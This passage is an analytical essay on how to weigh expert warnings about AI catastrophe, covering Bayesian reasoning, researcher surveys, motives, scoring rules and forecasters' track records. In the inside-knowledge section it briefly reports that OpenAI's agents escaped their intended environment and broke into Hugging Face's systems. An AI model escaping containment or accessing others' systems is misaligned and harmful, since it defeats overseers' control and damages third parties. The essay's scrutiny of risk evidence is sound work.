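Under Bayes' rule, an expert's warning counts like any other evidence. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't. One warning then raises a 5% credence to 9.5%. Five independent warnings multiply the odds by 32, which raises the credence from 5% to about 63%. If four of the five experts are only repeating the first, the five warnings together raise it only to 9.5%.

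Goldman proves the point about repetition with a case in which a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. For two experts, X and Y, the combined likelihood ratio is:

[P(X warns | danger) ÷ P(X warns | no danger)] × [P(Y warns | X warns, danger) ÷ P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)]

If Y always follows X, the second part is 1, and Y's warning adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong.

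Most real experts are somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. Suppose each of the other four experts would join the first warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 75% of the time if it isn't. Each of their warnings then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.2, and all five warnings together raise its probability from 5% to about 18%. Goldman says an expert can add something by using separate evidence or critically checking someone else's reasons. Gowers did the second when he read Yudkowsky and Soares, and Critch and Tsimerman. His opinion isn't independent of theirs, but he could have found their arguments weak.

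Coady's *When experts disagree* rejects Goldman's principle that a completely dependent opinion adds no evidence, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers may well provide some evidence if they chose their leader carefully. But if they would have abandoned a leader who was wrong, they are more likely to follow when the leader is right, and that already counts as evidence under Goldman's formula.

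By September 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from that July. They work on similar systems, read the same research and talk to one another, so their signatures shouldn't be counted as 1,386 independent warnings. This matters a great deal, because ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a probability from 5% to 98%. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun our ability to understand or control it, but doesn't mention extinction. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development.

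News coverage is another problem, because reporters look for people who are alarmed. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented warnings from nine AI experts. If each of 1,000 experts had a 2% chance of speaking out when the danger is real and a 1% chance when it isn't, any one warning would double the odds that the danger is real. But we should expect about 20 warnings if it is real and 10 if it isn't, so a total of exactly nine would be more than 40 times as likely if there were no danger, because the silence of the other 991 is also evidence. Nine is certainly not the total for AI, but a reader who knows only how many experts gave warnings, and not how many could have, can't tell whether those warnings make the danger more or less likely.

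### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys deal with this by contacting a fixed list of people, including those who aren't worried. Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for the organisation AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the latest with published results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that for this survey she wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, paid those who responded, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

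For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and let them describe their greatest worry in their own words. They sent it in the summer of 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine-learning conference, to find out how familiar they were with safety research and why their views differed.

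| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | about 17% | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% if the question specified loss of control |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same, with a third version limited to the next 100 years | Median 5%, 10% for loss of control, 5% within 100 years |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% to 8% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
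| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | about 110 | 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |

The narrower question, about loss of control, got the higher median, which can happen because different people answered each version. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median was also close to the divide between answers of 5% and answers of 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in who responds can move the median from 5% to 10%.

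A median also doesn't show how much people differ. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that 68% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The 3% found by O'Donovan and colleagues is compatible with all of this. More respondents named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%), but asking for one worry measures priorities, and people's top worry may be something they think is likely or unlikely. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, because it already does harm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain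 they are. Grace agrees that the answers are rough guesses, but thinks their main value is to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

The answer format can affect people's estimates even more than the question does. Grace describes an experiment from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny number, because someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. This is a good argument about people who already have a number in mind, but many respondents may make one up when they see the question.

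### The people who don't reply

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, while Grace puts it at 4%. The higher figure includes everyone who started the survey, and the lower one matches the number whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. By either count, more than nine in ten of those invited didn't take part, and in Grace's 2023 survey about 85% didn't.

Non-response can bias a survey if people's views affect whether they reply. Suppose half the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, and researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others. Then only a third of the researchers invited would hold that view, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

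Grace has some evidence against a large bias of this kind. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject probably didn't produce the result. But the second finding also weakens the survey as expert testimony, because if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure may depend little on their expertise.

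These checks can't detect researchers who refuse because they dislike the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the prominent researcher Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. When Grace asked people in 2024 why they weren't taking part, only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned fears about what such research could lead to, including support for slowing AI down.

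In the 2025 survey, only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any goal. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that publishing machine-learning research doesn't make someone an expert on AI catastrophe, even in Goldman's weaker sense.

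Researchers may have become more cautious since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In 2023, about 35% wanted slower progress and a similar share wanted faster progress, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. That would be a big change, but the 2023 question covered AI in general, and the comparison also depends on who took part in each survey and how many refused. Researchers can also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, so their support for one doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

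### Motives on every side

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to test the drugs they have most reason to believe in. Even so, knowing only who paid for a report would help a reader judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion.

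Almost everyone in AI has something to gain. AI companies, and employees who own shares in them, benefit if the public thinks their products are safe. They may also benefit from some kinds of alarm, because a system powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable to investors, and strict rules might keep out smaller rivals. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* covers doubts about the companies' calls for a slowdown, which China has described as a "Cold War tactic". Safety researchers often depend on donors who take the risk of extinction seriously, and many of their friends take it seriously too. Researchers who study AI's present harms compete with them for money and attention. People who have spent their careers building AI have a reason to hope that it won't be deadly.

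A motive doesn't make a statement false, but it can bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose a campaigner whose income depends on the danger would sound the alarm 95% of the time if it were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. If the danger had a 5% probability beforehand, the alarm raises it only to 5.3%. Now suppose an employee whose shares would lose value would speak out 20% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't. That warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the same 5% to about 17%. A company that would call its product safe in almost any circumstances provides very little evidence by doing so.

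Coxon gave up his job, which makes it less likely that he was promoting his employer. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". But giving up a job over a belief is better evidence that someone is sincere than that the belief is true.

Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because outsiders find it hard to detect. The people who award degrees, review papers and confirm one another's findings may all share it. AI safety is vulnerable to such a bias because many people enter the field only after becoming worried. Mainstream AI research has the opposite problem, since people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to join or stay.

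### Inside knowledge

Company staff have one advantage over outsiders. They use models before release and see results that their employers keep private. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study confirm that such evidence exists. The paper by Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues, whose authors include senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, contains another example that outsiders could not have worked out for themselves. It reports that AI wrote less than 10% of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

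Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training models, also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their concern. Coxon's account is evidence of what insiders believe, but outsiders can't easily check it, and those beliefs may or may not come from something only insiders have seen.

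An insider's alarm deserves extra weight when it concerns something the insider could observe, particularly if outsiders can confirm part of it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki knows what his company's methods can do, and his statement is awkward for a company in a race. It also followed a public failure, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models as a result. His statement is therefore good evidence that current controls are inadequate, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

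Insiders' estimates of the risk of extinction deserve less extra weight. Hubinger says more than 10% within a decade. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in the Jerusalem Post, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and that Irving gave no date for his 50%. Some of the differences come from these dates and conditions, but if private test results settled the question, people with access to them would probably agree more closely. Irving explains his figure by citing unresolved debates, which outsiders can follow too.

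An insider who joined a company unconcerned and became alarmed by what they saw there gives outsiders new evidence, while one who was already alarmed may just be repeating an old opinion from a more impressive job. Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so he was probably worried about extinction long before he saw the company's models. His view that the risk from existing models is low may tell outsiders more, because he can observe those models directly and his long-standing concern would give him no reason to play down the danger. METR reached a similar view of the company's mid-July models.

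## What a record of past predictions can show

The last of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is an expert's track record. Many people who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe have made other predictions, and the deadlines for some of those have passed. We can learn from them if there is a fair way to score them and if skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

### How to mark a forecast

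The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Lower is better for both. These are the penalties for three forecasts of rain:

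| Stated chance of rain | Brier, if it rains | Brier, if it stays dry | Logarithmic, if it rains | Logarithmic, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Suppose it rains on eight out of ten days. The average Brier penalty is then 0.16 for someone who always says 80%, and 0.20 for someone who always says either 60% or 100%. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. Anyone who said 100% gets an infinite penalty after one dry day, and later successes can't offset it.

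Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect the best mark by stating their true credence. For the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* expects a penalty of:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second part is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were just the size of the difference between forecast and result, someone who thought the chance of rain was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%. Such a rule would encourage people to exaggerate their confidence.

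The logarithmic score is also directly linked to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' total penalties on the same questions is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A forecaster who finishes 3 points ahead assigned about 20 times as much probability to what happened as the other did.

### Catching someone who exaggerates rare risks

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, and another, with a worse general record, puts it at one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the first forecaster's better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate, because no scoring rule noticeably penalises forecasters for habitually exaggerating tiny risks.

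Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never gives a probability below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

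Detecting G's habit takes so many forecasts because it affects only one question in a hundred and worsens the score very little even then. Averaged over all questions, the habit worsens the logarithmic score by an amount roughly proportional to the square of G's 1% minimum, and the Brier score by an amount roughly proportional to its cube. Luck affects both scores far more. The number of forecasts needed to detect a small difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, which gives 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

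But this calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, like two students who sit different exams. If they answer the same questions, they get identical marks whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and most of the luck cancels out. On the remaining questions, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score averages about 0.0025 per question, and the variance of that lead is also about 0.0025. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected total lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation. Using the usual bell-curve approximation, the number of questions is:

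1.645² × 0.0025 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

Since only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, F and G would need to answer about 110,000 questions overall. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score. Few people will ever answer that many, but a tester can ask only about rare events, which brings the number back to about 1,100.

An even simpler test uses only one forecaster's record. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of that result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result favours a one-in-a-million forecast for each event over the 1% forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 20. If just one of the 300 events had happened, the evidence would favour the 1% forecast by about 500 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the habit "simply empirically undetectable".

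Their objection still matters a good deal in practice. Few forecasters have answered 300 questions about events this unlikely, and such questions are seldom independent. If the 300 events came in ten groups of 30, and each group happened or failed to happen together, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, even if the forecaster was right to give each event a 1% chance. Seeing none would therefore be little evidence against the forecaster. Smaller risks require more questions, about 30,000 independent ones to catch someone who says one in 10,000 when the truth is close to zero. A person can also be well calibrated on floods and bankruptcies and still exaggerate the risk from AI.

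Narayanan and Kapoor add that proper scores can push estimates up. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million gets the best expected score by stating the mean, about 0.34%, which is 34 times the median. They suggest the median may be closer to what we would call a person's true belief. But the driver who had to cross a bridge that might be cracked also needed the mean, so this is hard to count as a fault in the scores.

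Forecasts about the distant future are also hard to score because the answers arrive decades later or never. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's estimates. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this result but doubt that it applies to AI catastrophe. When there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's estimates is to start from the medians published after the last tournament, so forecasters could agree without learning anything.

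### Whether skill carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecast wouldn't change their minds about aliens, because the subject is too different from elections, and they think the same applies to forecasts of extinction from AI.

The example is a little unfair to forecasters. People who predict elections well have often learned general habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and adjusting their estimates in small steps. Those habits would help with almost any subject, and a forecaster with them would be unlikely to announce an alien landing without evidence.

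But habits that work on short-range questions can mislead on long-range ones. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which may be a good rule for the next six months and a bad one for the next thirty years. Sempere also imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe, such as a pandemic. If that is the chance each year, there is about an even chance of getting through the first 34 years without one. Until one happens, people who say 0% will have a better record than people who correctly say 2%.

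There is little direct evidence about how well people can predict events many years ahead. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 judgement that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for predictions five years ahead. A 2023 study was more encouraging. Experts' predictions of slow-moving political changes over 25 years had a Brier score of 0.07. Whether this shows skill depends on how often the changes happened. If only 8% of the possible changes happened, someone who gave each one an 8% chance would also have scored about 0.07.

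Even people with good short-range records disagree about AI. Sempere says his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than do the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its tournament.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about forecasting AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy. Milestones happen often enough for a forecaster to build a record, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success on past ones is evidence of skill on future ones. The definition of a milestone still matters. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the site Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams, from which they thought policymakers could learn very little.

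### Yudkowsky's record

Most well-known estimates of AI catastrophe come from individuals who never answered hundreds of tournament questions. Their records consist of essays, interviews and remarks on stage, usually without probabilities. In 2022, shortly after Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the best humanity could now hope for was to "die with dignity", Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued against giving his estimates special weight. Garfinkel thought they should count no more than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He gave these examples:

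- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world.
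- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, using arguments that relied heavily on a very sudden rise in AI's abilities.
- In 2016 he gave a central place to "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Later critics argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about this.

Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account when making new predictions.

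Only the first two are forecasts whose dates have clearly passed. The nanotechnology forecast is the more relevant of the two because it was also a confident prediction of doom from a new technology. Its failure can't be explained only by the fact that people had to survive to check it, because the technology never arrived.

The 2008 forecast has done badly on computing power, since progress has depended on enormous amounts of it, but it may yet do better on self-improvement. METR's study of Anthropic found that AI is already speeding up its own development, though at a large company rather than in a basement, as Yudkowsky imagined. Hanson's record from the debate is mixed too. He was more accurate about computing power and data, but he praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel now considers a dead end. The last two examples are disputes about whether arguments were strong enough, so they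 count against Yudkowsky only if his critics are right.

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would give a better impression. He thought the selection was fair because people already admired Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. After a long discussion, he also conceded that he had used the examples that came to mind first, hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, and might drop the example about coherence arguments. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

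A selected list of someone's past predictions can show that they have made serious mistakes, but not how often. Two failed forecasts would be a poor record out of four but might be a good one out of forty.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who make no bold claims avoid embarrassing failures but may not discover anything. Ngo also pointed out that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had listed many points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky. Ngo expected other alignment researchers to accept most of these points too, and counted this as a success that Garfinkel had left out. Other commenters thought it unreasonable to judge Yudkowsky by what he wrote at 20, and compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school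 essay. Garfinkel answered that, unlike most school essays, the forecast had led Yudkowsky to found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent the disaster.

Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but his best reply was that this is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky's credences deserve unusual weight. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have thought about their idea for longer than anyone else, but they may be attached to it, and some were early only because they were willing to be confident before the evidence came in.

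Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He wanted people to correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight, because he thought the main value of listening to people like him was learning which ideas to take seriously. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, objected that the numbers matter a great deal for some decisions. For example, if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the figure is 50%.

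Garfinkel's distinction holds up even if we reject most of his examples. Yudkowsky was right that advanced AI deserved attention long before most people gave it any. That is a good reason to read his arguments carefully, but a much weaker reason to put the chance of AI catastrophe at 95% rather than at Garfinkel's own estimate, in the low to middle single digits for this century. Someone who gave it a 5% chance in 2005 would also have had good reason to work on the problem.

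### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, though he added that "it might be 10 years".

Those ten years have passed, and the profession has grown. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Nine years after the forecast, Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official US projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

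In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Gans considers the prediction to be within Hinton's expertise but thinks the advice depended on many things outside it.

Hinton's advice was clearly bad, because a young doctor who followed it would have given up a well-paid career for nothing. The job figures are weaker evidence about his prediction, because radiologists do more than interpret scans, and demand for scans has risen as the population has aged. Hinton also didn't say which scans he meant or how to measure "better". He was still far too confident in calling the prediction "completely obvious".

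If we read that phrase as at least 95% confidence that hospitals would need far fewer radiologists within ten years, the outcome would favour a colleague who had given it 50% by a likelihood ratio of at least 10. That would be substantial evidence that Hinton was overconfident about how quickly AI changes a profession. It would be weak evidence about his judgement of the technology itself, where he has a much more impressive success, having backed neural networks for decades while most of his field preferred other methods. People repeat the radiology forecast because it failed so memorably, which makes it a poor sample of his predictions.

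Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI catastrophe depends on how capable he expects machines to become and how quickly he expects institutions to hand work over to them. His radiology forecast is a reason for caution about his judgement of institutions, but a much weaker reason to doubt his judgement of what machines will be able to do.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The piece is a year-by-year story of AI's development. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a better-known scenario that ends with AI systems able to take control from humanity.

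*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded each of them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact totals don't mean much. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, which is normal for a story where each year builds on the last. Specific technical claims did better than claims about society. One of the most impressive predictions was of the amount of computing power used in the largest training run of 2024.

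In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the whole scenario with Kokotajlo and found it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had expected that models would write notes to themselves while working on a problem, that they would then work in teams that check one another's output, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. All of this happened. He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations where an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results.

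He was wrong about several things. He expected new factories to end the shortage of AI chips in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He thought companies would create capable agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used mathematics, programming and web research. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would help divide the internet into separate political territories, and this mostly didn't happen. He expected the US to limit chip exports to China in 2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the scenario, notes that the limits came in 2022. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the number is already above a billion.

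Luck is a weak explanation for getting this much detail right. If a scenario makes five independent bold predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck, the chance that all five come true is about 1 in 3,000. If a thousand people had published such scenarios in 2021, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them got all five right. But far fewer than a thousand people published anything so detailed, and Kokotajlo got many more than five things right.

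It is harder to tell whether he did better than a simple method would have. He told Collier that he had extended existing trends in model size and kept asking what the obvious next step would be. Anyone could have done the same, but few people in 2021 took the trends seriously enough to write down what they implied. The record therefore supports both his judgement about the pace of AI and the method of extending trends.

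Kokotajlo's record is much less informative about catastrophe. Nothing in his scenario up to 2026 tests whether people will lose control of AI or what would happen if they did. He put the chance of the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument at 65%, but many steps in that argument concern how companies, governments and the public behave. Those steps are closer to his social predictions, where his record is weaker.

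### How to read a record

A forecaster's record should include every prediction, or at least a sample chosen without looking at the results. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of ten startling events while everyone else gives them 5%, and one of them happens. People will remember that success, which favours the forecaster by a factor of 12. But the full record, including the nine failures, favours everyone else by about 200 to 1.

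The record also needs a baseline for comparison, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Someone who predicted every year that AI would not cause a catastrophe has been right every time, but anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have been right too. For AI's abilities, extending the trend is the harder baseline to beat, so someone who predicted in 2021 that models would improve deserves little credit unless they also predicted how.

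Bold correct predictions should earn the most credit, if the forecaster had good reasons for making them. Someone who gave 60% to an outcome that others gave 5% deserves far more credit for being right than someone who said 95% when others said 90%. But as one commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out, someone who is certain that a fair coin will land heads hasn't shown any skill when it does. It helps to look at what forecasters wrote beforehand and how they treated their mistakes. Dan Luu's review of futurists, which Sempere quotes, found that people who applied a few big ideas to every subject did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. The more accurate futurists knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their errors.

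Finally, the past questions should be similar to the present claim in subject, time span and rarity. Kokotajlo's scenario is close to a question about what AI agents will do in 2028, fairly close to one about whether AI will automate AI research, and far from one about whether people would survive the result. A good record of predicting how governments respond to crises would be more relevant to that last question than another correct forecast of a test score.

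## How AI experts and superforecasters have done on AI

The records of Yudkowsky, Hinton and Kokotajlo are hard to compare because each chose what to predict. In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline, and the organisers score every answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's report counts 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. (A later post by the Forecasting Research Institute gives the two numbers the other way round.)

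Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and at the end each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, as well as written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The gap was nearly as wide for nuclear war, where nuclear experts put the chance of extinction at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, so part of the gap over AI may have little to do with AI. Experts may give higher estimates because they know more about how a danger could kill everyone, or because people who already thought it could were more likely to study it.

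Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later blamed fatigue and the slow exchange of written comments, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But fatigue is probably not the main explanation, because the institute's smaller 2023 study, which used video calls, hardly narrowed the gap either.

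The experts behind the 3% estimate were also an unusual sample of their fields. They were willing to spend months thinking about human extinction, and about 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives extinction risk a high priority. Only 9% of the superforecasters had been to one.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

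| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes had a common cause, since language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a person who misjudged that would have missed all four. If we count them as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. If they had been independent, the factor would be 65, because the chance of all four together would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in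 500 on the experts'.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

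In both subjects, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Four AI outcomes are too few to show whether the AI experts understood AI better or whether experts generally tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI in these years.

Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, however, they didn't beat the mechanical methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Those methods suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat extending the trend.

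The organisers had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried about extinction, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk. This is only weak evidence that skill is irrelevant, because the questions covered few years and only some were about AI. A bigger test will be possible in 2030, when more of the questions fall due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

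### A panel that can change its mind

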